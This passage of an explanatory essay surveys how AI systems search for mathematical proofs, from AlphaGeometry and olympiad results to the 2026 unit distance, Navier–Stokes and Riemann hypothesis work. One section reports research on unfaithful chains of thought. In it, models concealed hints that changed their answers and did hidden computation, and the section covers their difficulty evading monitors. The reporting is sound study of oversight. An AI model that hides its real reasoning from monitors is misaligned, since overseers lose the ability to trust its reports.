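|---|---|
| None (symbolic engine only) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

On this small test, good suggestions made more difference than a wide search. The version with human rules ran on 250 processors for 1.5 hours to match AlphaGeometry's computation, so its lower score reflects worse suggestions rather than less search. AlphaGeometry normally keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions, but it still solved 21 problems when it kept only eight.

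The model learned from 100 million theorems that the symbolic engine had derived from random diagrams, and it hadn't seen any human proofs. About 9% of the theorems needed extra points. The Lyapunov network was also trained on problems generated from their solutions.

### Gold medals without a proof tree

A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with proofs in ordinary prose, which human judges graded. Each scored 35 points out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, and DeepMind used a version of Gemini with extra training in mathematics. Neither system needed to search a tree of Lean states, although a model can also search by trying out and abandoning ideas in its written reasoning.

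Two other systems reached the same level with formal proofs. *Aristotle* (2025) describes one of them, a system of the same name from the company Harmonic. Like AlphaProof, it uses a model to suggest steps for a tree search in Lean. The model has more than 200 billion weights. A language model also writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (smaller statements that the main proof can use) and translates them into Lean. The tree search attempts each lemma, and the language model then revises the plan to account for the ones the search couldn't prove. Aristotle also retrains on its own attempts at the problem, as AlphaProof does.

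ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a complete Lean proof, reads the errors, and revises the proof until Lean accepts it, instead of searching a tree of individual proof steps. The *Aristotle* report notes that the two approaches reached gold-medal level at the same time, and that the lead on other benchmarks had alternated between step-by-step and whole-proof systems for two years. None of the gold-level systems solved Problem 6.

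### Sampling, branching and checking

"Search" in these systems can mean repeated sampling or branching. In repeated sampling, the model makes many independent attempts at the whole problem. In branching search, it returns to an unfinished proof and tries a different continuation, so it can reuse a good beginning. Checking which attempts or steps are valid is separate from both kinds of search, and can be done by a person, Lean or the model itself.

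Revising a failed proof falls between sampling and branching. *Compile to Compress* (2026) puts fresh attempts and repairs in one tree, with the problem at the root. A fresh attempt adds a branch at the root, and a repair adds one to an earlier failure. The simplest version chooses at random where to add each branch, which produces a mixture of fresh attempts and long chains of repairs.

In theory, saving partial progress can make an enormous difference. Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prover Agent*, analyze a proof with m parts, each of which the model gets right with probability p. A whole-proof attempt succeeds only if every part is right, whereas lemmas let the system prove the parts in smaller groups and keep each success. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as

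$$N_{\text{whole}} \sim p^{-m}, \qquad N_{\text{lemmas}} \sim p^{-s},$$

where s is the number of parts in the largest group. With six parts and a one-in-five chance for each, whole proofs would take about 15,600 attempts. Three lemmas with two parts each would take about 25 attempts apiece, or 75 in all, plus a few to put them together. The calculation assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently and that the system can think of suitable lemmas.

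Measured gains from branching have been much smaller. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, compared repeated sampling with tree search using the same 2024 model and the same number of calls to it. In their tree search, the model writes a whole proof, Lean finds the first error, and the steps before the error become branches from which later attempts can continue. They tested both methods on the 244 problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics:

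| Calls to the model per problem | Independent whole proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

At the largest budget, branching solved about six more problems. Training made a much bigger difference. The fully trained model solved 50.0% of problems with 32 independent attempts, while the model it started from solved 42.2% with 6,400.

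The calculation by Baba and colleagues probably overestimates the benefit because failures aren't independent. Going from 32 attempts to 102,400 raised the success rate by only about ten percentage points, so on most of the remaining problems the model was probably missing an idea that no number of retries is likely to supply. The comparison may also underestimate how much branching can help AlphaProof, because Xin and colleagues' search had no learned estimate of the distance to a proof and was rewarded only for reaching new states.

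A simple loop of writing and checking also solved as many Erdős problems as a more elaborate system, but branching can matter more on other tasks. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) compared methods on Game24, where the player combines numbers to make 24, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On Game24, an improved tree search got 85.3% at the largest budget, while picking the best of several independent answers got 54.1%. On GSM8K, the scores were 58.4% and 53.4%. The gap may be larger on Game24 because a poor first move often makes 24 impossible to reach, so it helps to abandon that line early. However, the standard AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on both tasks when its budget went from medium to large.

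*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives another reason to branch. A model can become anchored to one approach, and keeping several unfinished proofs open makes it easier to switch.

### How much checking adds

Checking can help even when the checker is fallible. SU-01, a fairly small model that writes proofs in prose, scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO problems when it answered each in a single pass. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, then had the same model look for errors in its proofs, write a report on them and revise, over several rounds and sometimes several independent runs. The score rose to 35, enough for gold. These are the points for each problem:

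| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| With checking and revision | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |

On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 15 with a single pass to 35 with checking. Checking may not account for all of the improvement, because the second method also used more computation and made more attempts. The grading also differed, since a program marked the single-pass answers and human experts marked the others.

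The term "single pass" is also loose here, because SU-01's first draft of a solution had a median length of 106,000 tokens on the USA problems. That left the model plenty of room to revise its reasoning before it gave an answer.

Lean checks proofs more reliably and can catch mistakes that are easy to miss in prose. In one informal proof for the 2025 IMO, Aristotle's language model used "decreasing" for sequences that always go down, sequences that never go up, and sequences that go down at some point. The argument depended on the differences between these meanings. Aristotle found and repaired the mistake while translating the proof into Lean.

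Lean's feedback also lets a system succeed with few attempts. Baba and colleagues' Prover Agent uses small models that write whole proofs, revise them in response to Lean's error messages, and try lemmas when the direct approach fails. It solved 88.1% of miniF2F with at most 260 attempts per problem. Its models are newer than the one Xin and colleagues tested, so the method alone doesn't explain the result. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version of the benchmark with two TPU-minutes of search per problem.

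### The 2026 olympiad

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, announced perfect scores on that year's IMO problems. RedNote calls its result the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. With so many systems at the maximum, IMO scores can no longer show which way of finding proofs works best.

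## Is a long chain of thought a search?

If the olympiad systems that wrote proofs in prose were searching, much of the search must have happened in their chains of thought. The best-documented chain of thought on an open question comes from a later OpenAI model, which in May 2026 disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane.

### The unit distance problem

How many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane? With five points, the maximum is seven pairs. Nobody knows the maximum for large n, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows. With unit spacing, points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n.

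In 1946 Erdős showed that a finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, most points have 12 neighbors at distance one, because 3² + 4² = 5² supplies diagonal neighbors as well as straight ones. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbors, but they are more grid steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* works out that a 16 × 16 grid has 976 unit distances with the first spacing and only 912 with the second. Choosing the best spacing for each n gives about

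$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero, so this is barely faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The best upper bound that anyone has proved, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and leaves a lot of room.

OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many n there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number whose value the proof didn't give. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

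### From the grid to number fields

Erdős's grid works because of how primes factor in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives, for example,

$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i,$$

and both results are √65 away from zero. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, and so the number of neighbors. But it also makes the numbers bigger, which calls for a bigger grid, and that eats up nearly all of the gain.

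The new construction keeps the same few primes and changes the number system. A number field extends the fractions by adding solutions of a polynomial equation, and its degree is the number of coordinates needed to describe one of its numbers. In a suitable field of degree 2f, each of t chosen primes splits into f pairs of factors instead of one, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. The numbers of the field form a grid in 2f dimensions, and the construction projects a bounded piece of this grid onto the plane.

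Some of the choices go to waste, because the factors are "ideals", which don't always correspond to actual numbers. At least one choice in H^f survives, for some constant H. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the company's write-up of the proof, then arrives at

$$\text{pairs} \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, e^{\gamma f/2}, \qquad n \le e^{Bf}, \qquad \gamma = t \log 2 - \log H,$$

where B doesn't depend on f. Together these give at least ½·n^(1+γ/(2B)) pairs. As long as γ is positive, the gain is a fixed power of n, however large the field becomes. The difficult part is to find an endless sequence of fields in which the chosen primes keep splitting while H stays the same. Number theorists have known how to build such sequences since the 1960s.

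A search like AlphaEvolve's, which scores each construction by counting pairs of points at unit distance, would probably have rejected this construction. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The advantage over the grid appears only at enormous n, and showing it requires a proof.

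### What "one shot" means

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics or put it inside a program that searches over proof strategies. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Another AI wrote the prompt, which required a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. An AI grading system reported high confidence in the answer before any person examined it.

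*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* says that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". The paper is a checked and simplified version of the disproof by nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom. "In one shot" here means one answer to one prompt. The answer still took many forward passes, since Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model produced hundreds of pages before it finished.

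After the discovery, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. Even with the most compute, the internal model succeeded only about half the time, according to Understanding AI. That is still a high rate for a problem open for 80 years. If attempts are independent, five of them would produce at least one proof about 97% of the time, whereas FunSearch needed about a million programs per experiment. Understanding AI also reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to find a disproof by giving it a small hint.

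These figures cover one problem, which OpenAI chose to measure because the model had already solved it. More generally, Epoch AI complains that announced AI successes are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose the problems their models failed to solve.

Writing in prose probably helped. The proof takes 18 pages and cites deep theorems by name. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because one of those theorems wasn't in Lean's library and had to be derived from scratch. A system that searched one Lean tactic at a time would have needed far more steps to reach the same result.

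### Dead ends and a wrong order

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* starts by working out how good a counterexample would have to be. It checks whether many copies of Erdős's grid could amplify the gain (they dilute it), and then goes through a long series of other ideas. These are a few of the early ones:

| Idea | Why the text drops it |
|---|---|
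| Add up every subset of a set of unit vectors | Gives only about n log n pairs |
| Take directions from the corners of regular polygons | Too few directions for the number of points |
| Copy dense arrangements from finite number systems | They needn't exist in the real plane |
| Treat the points as a rigid framework, to prove the conjecture | Equal lengths are too special a case for the general theory |

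The sixth page of the text notes that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations, but that the degree may be enormous. The text describes this first as an obstacle to proving the conjecture and then as a possible source of counterexamples. Something close to the winning idea, a sequence of fields in which one fixed prime keeps splitting, appears by the ninth page but isn't pursued right away. A long stretch follows on a different way of getting unit distances from number fields. This approach depends on a quantity for which no bound is found, and the text eventually describes it as "a serious stress test rather than a solution".

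The fixed primes return later, and most of the final ingredients are present by page 52. One problem is balancing γ's two terms. Choosing the primes first and then forcing a field to split all of them makes H so large that γ becomes negative. Page 56 reverses the order by choosing the field first and then looking for primes that split in it. These primes may be very large, but that only makes δ smaller, and any positive δ disproves the conjecture.

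The text also comes close to a simpler proof. Page 55 includes the question of why a single prime wouldn't be enough, with the tentative answer that the wasted choices cancel the gain. After reading the AI's proof, Sawin found that a single prime is enough if the construction uses high powers of its factors.

All of this comes from what OpenAI calls a "rewritten summary" of the model's chain of thought. The company has published the final answer word for word but not the original chain of thought, which no outside expert has seen, according to Scientific American. If the rewriting added no ideas, the summary shows which approaches the model considered and what objections it raised. It doesn't show how long the model spent on each approach, how many it dropped without comment, or how much of the apparent doubt and resolve was in the original wording. A summary can also make the reasoning look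 more purposeful than it was.

### Bloom's four conditions

Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, gives four conditions in the *Remarks* that a mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction:

1. Spend significant time on the problem.
2. Seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős repeatedly said he believed it.
3. Believe that other number fields are worth a long exploration.
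4. Know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind these sequences of fields, to see that existing results can finish the job.

The prompt met the first condition and helped with the second, because it presented proof and disproof as equally good outcomes. The fourth depends on stored knowledge, which language models have in abundance. Sawin explains why the remaining condition, the third, put people off. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one new field and let the points spread out. Every choice of field gives the same growth rate as the original grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

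People might have found a counterexample with more encouragement. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found one if someone had assembled them to look for it, and Timothy Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few short hints. Later events support them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that conjecture a good deal, and said that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

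### Two readings

The chain of thought looks like an explicit search carried out in text, even though no outside program ran it. In it, the model proposes constructions, estimates how many pairs each would give, drops most of them and goes back to one it had set aside. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, writes that the model tried a vast array of ideas, most of them aimed at a counterexample, and moved through them quickly until it reached the crucial one.

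On the other reading, the model had good intuition and needed the space to write out its calculations. A long calculation doesn't fit into one forward pass, even when it involves no choices. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers, for example, takes many written steps but no search. Much of the published text is calculation of this sort, and number fields come up by page six, after fairly few alternatives. If a system tries a few dozen ideas and one of them settles an 80-year-old problem, much of its success is due to whatever proposed those ideas.

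Length alone therefore isn't evidence of search. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average of under $3 each. Several answers first marked wrong were right; the model had found errors in the human solutions. A well-defined calculation usually has a recognizable starting point and standard methods, so these problems probably required less exploration than the unit distance problem did, although a correct final answer doesn't show how many false starts came before it.

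Both readings fit the unit distance case. The model searched, in the sense that it tested and rejected candidates, but the search was short because its candidates were good. It would help to know how the model came up with such good candidates.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reasoning models start as base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that this training alone raised one model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its chains of thought grew much longer.

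The training might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might make it favor good answers that it could already produce occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose there are two questions, and two models solve them at these rates:

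| | Question A | Question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but it no longer produces the rare successes on question B that repeated attempts would have found before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. The base models also already assigned a fair probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more efficient at sampling what they could already do. If so, training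 does for chains of thought what it did for AlphaProof's tactics, by moving the computation for repeated attempts from the question at hand to an earlier stage.

One reply is that pass@k overstates ability by counting lucky guesses. The answers in one popular mathematics benchmark are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that tries hundreds of times can hit some of them with bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k tested on recent competition problems. But luck can't explain all of the base models' correct answers, because Yue and colleagues had checked some of their reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to hard problems.

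Other researchers found that models gained new abilities when the training changed. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and the model learned to solve some puzzles that its base model failed however often it tried. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems that combined two made-up operations on strings of letters. The model could then handle combinations of more than two.

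Performance with many attempts also depends on the task. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gave conventional models many attempts and a perfect verifier to pick the correct ones. On some tasks these models came close to the average performance of reasoning models, but on others a large gap remained.

For long proofs, the difference between adding an ability and making an answer likelier becomes less clear. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time would succeed more than once in three. The first model could already produce every step, but only the second could plausibly solve the problem in a few attempts. Without a reliable checker, nobody could find the first model's one correct proof among 70,000 attempts. Most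 experiments in this dispute also used small models from 2025, and OpenAI hasn't said how the base version of its unit distance model would have done.

*Global CoT Analysis* merges similar steps from many chains of thought on the same prompt into a single map. The maps were on average 35 times smaller than the original text, which suggests that separate chains often take similar steps.

### When backtracking helps

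If chains of thought work by searching, turning back from mistakes should be useful. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, Qwen and Llama, learning Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, and it improved far more under reinforcement learning than Llama did. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when it was trained on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked too, so the improvement came from the habits rather than from seeing correct answers.

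But written backtracking isn't always the best use of computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained some models to write out searches, including dead ends, and others to give solutions directly. With equal computation, the direct models could make many independent attempts. They did better at Countdown, while the backtracking models did better at Sudoku. Reinforcement learning then helped the backtracking models find better search strategies. It improved the direct models' results when they had one attempt but worsened them when they had many, much as Yue and colleagues observed.

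Much of the apparent reconsideration in ordinary reasoning models also leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight of them wrote after reaching a first candidate answer, and found that they mostly confirmed it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that chains with a larger share of abandoned steps were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Hard questions produce more dead ends, but deleting the failed branches from a chain and letting the model continue raised its accuracy, so the branches themselves contributed to the errors. An outside program can remove a bad candidate, but when a model writes out its search, its failed attempts stay in the context and affect what it writes next.

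### Does the text show the real computation?

A chain of thought may leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

The text can also have little to do with how the model finds the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. Models trained on steps from other mazes did about as well, and sometimes better. Those models wrote text that looked like a search but couldn't have been the search that solved the maze.

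A model can also search without writing the search down. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It did much better when it could write a row of meaningless dots before answering. The dots allowed more computation, which the model used to compare combinations that appear nowhere in the text. It needed special training to do this, so ordinary models may not do it much.

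Models can probably do less of their reasoning without writing it down when problems are harder. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models had difficulty keeping the relevant steps out of the text. The estimates in the unit distance proof are long and depend on one another, so the original chain of thought very likely contains most of them. It is less clear whether it also contains the reasons for trying number fields, because a model could make a choice like that within a few forward passes. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores ideas much less efficiently than people do, but he allowed that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each written step.

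## How were the largest open problems of 2026 solved?

An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in response to a single prompt. In September 2026 the company had about 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluids that carries a $1 million prize. An agent is a copy of a language model that works on its own for hours, running code and looking things up. In November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and in December an internal version of Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in five pages.

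### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

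The question is whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup, or singularity. The prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough to solve it. Versions A and B state that the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D state that some smooth starting motion, combined with some smooth force, leads to a breakdown.

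Versions C and D let a mathematician work backward, much as Alfarano and colleagues built stable systems from their Lyapunov functions. Rearranging the first equation gives

$$f = \partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\,\Delta u,$$

so anyone can choose a velocity that becomes infinite and compute the force that would produce it. Nearly always, that force isn't smooth either, which breaks the rules. The hard part is finding a motion whose terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that a smooth force remains. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the one its agents found, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

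### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, the company set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other major questions. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. For Navier–Stokes, some groups got versions A and B and others got C and D, so the company didn't have to guess whether blowup happens.

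The agents also got some easier problems. One was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can, which surprised the researchers. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler solution in the new prompts.

The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. They also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further when it became available. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance.

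The agents produced the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If the winning group of about 10,000 agents wrote most of these, each agent wrote roughly 13 million tokens on average. Work on the other problems, including Euler, used another 170 billion tokens, and no other Millennium problem was solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the computing cost at several million dollars.

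This was explicit search at two levels. The agents exchanged ideas in messages, while people compared the groups' progress and decided where to send more agents. AlphaProof uses a formula to decide which branch of its tree to explore next, whereas here the researchers made that decision themselves, only a few times.

### Where the agents started

Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out the general strategy. After 2013, most specialists looked for blowups by simulating a fluid on a computer and then proving that the errors in the simulation were small enough. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead built a fluid motion without computers, using an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution, but the whole "infinite cascade" blows up. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up in this way. Each layer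 needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, so the method did not solve the prize problem.

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team relied heavily on this work, and so did a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The pair used several companies' models and made slow progress for most of a year. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work the pair did using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies seeing that work but can't rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models.

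Counts of agents and tokens leave out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's contribution. A fluid can move in infinitely many ways, and they had found a small family of motions worth examining. They also left a precise goal of keeping the cascade while making the force smooth. The agents' search was enormous, but it began relatively close to an answer for a problem that was 90 years old.

OpenAI's solution also uses the outside force that versions C and D allow. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

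### From OpenAI's October result to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(n) for every n up to X is a weighted way of counting primes, and the total is close to X. How close depends on where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. If none of these zeros has a real part above θ, then, leaving out smaller factors,

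$$\Big|\sum_{n \le X} \Lambda(n) - X\Big| \lesssim X^{\theta}.$$

The Riemann hypothesis is that θ can be 1/2, the smallest possible value.

Before October 2026, nobody had proved this for any θ below 1. On October 6 OpenAI released a proof for θ = 7/8, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. For X = 10¹⁶, this limits the error to about 10¹⁴, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁸. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need them. It combined existing ideas, including techniques pioneered by two of the number theorists who later studied the proof, in a way nobody had noticed.

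Earlier in the year, an internal version of Claude had also shown that more than 67.25% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, according to an abstract by the mathematician Lamzouri. Alpöge and his Anthropic colleague Ralph Furman verified the result.

Alpöge announced the full proof on November 20 in a four-page note, which Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarizes. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for finite number systems, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution with multiplicity m, which means that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting each as many times as its multiplicity. It follows that

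$$mN \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

If m can grow without D growing too fast, this gives a tight limit on N. A version for ordinary primes would need a substitute for multiplicity, because whole numbers have no derivatives.

### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

Alpöge says he provided the direction. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting and looked for a corresponding setting where they might prove the real hypothesis. There he and Claude found a determinant that acted like Stepanov's polynomial with multiplicity two.

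Getting a higher multiplicity required theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function on one mathematical group into a symmetric function on another. Claude suggested linking many of them in a chain, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. It proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge says this was one of tens of suggestions that amazed him. He had little experience with this branch of mathematics, so he relied on Claude's technical knowledge for much of what followed.

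Claude compiled the note's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a determinant in the style of Stepanov. From October 19 the two worked with a new proof of the finite version that depended only on the sign of one quantity, and on October 20 they settled on a sum of Λ(n) that gives smaller numbers more weight.

OpenAI's October release probably influenced this work too. It included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, and Alpöge recognized the proof as Stepanov's argument without multiplicity. If the release did influence the work, a result from one company's model helped a person decide how to direct another company's model.

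It is hard to say how much of this was search. Claude's suggestion about the chain looks like learned intuition, since it was a specific guess that turned out to be right. But a list of the ingredients that worked doesn't show how many others failed, and Alpöge recalls "incredible confusion" along the way. The account of who contributed what also comes from one of the two participants, who says he is paraphrasing Claude's summaries in the parts he doesn't know well.

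### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code because a prose draft written with Claude had passed 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

Rubinstein compiled every file and ran the proof through two independently written checkers, which found no errors. According to Maier, other volunteers confirmed that the final statement matches the definition of the hypothesis already in Lean's main library. The proof is correct, but as of late November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

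The original proof was much longer than necessary. On November 25, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. That edition is deliberately compact, but even the readable edition has only about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original. Rubinstein reports that the compact version also passed all its checks.

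### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator T turns vectors into other vectors. A subspace M is invariant if T never moves a vector out of it. For ordinary matrices with complex entries, some vector always keeps its direction or becomes zero, so the line through it is an invariant subspace. In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such vector. For instance, the operator

$$S(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = (0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

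moves every coordinate one place to the right, and no nonzero vector keeps its direction. But S still has an invariant subspace, consisting of the vectors that begin with 0.

The question is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has a well-behaved notion of length and angle, and "separable" means that it is not too large. Claude's answer is no. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that Claude's paper is five pages long and that a computer check succeeded.

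AlphaEvolve's method would have trouble with this problem. An operator with no such subspace has to satisfy

$$\overline{\text{span}}\{v,\ Tv,\ T^2v,\ \dots\} = H \quad \text{for every } v \ne 0,$$

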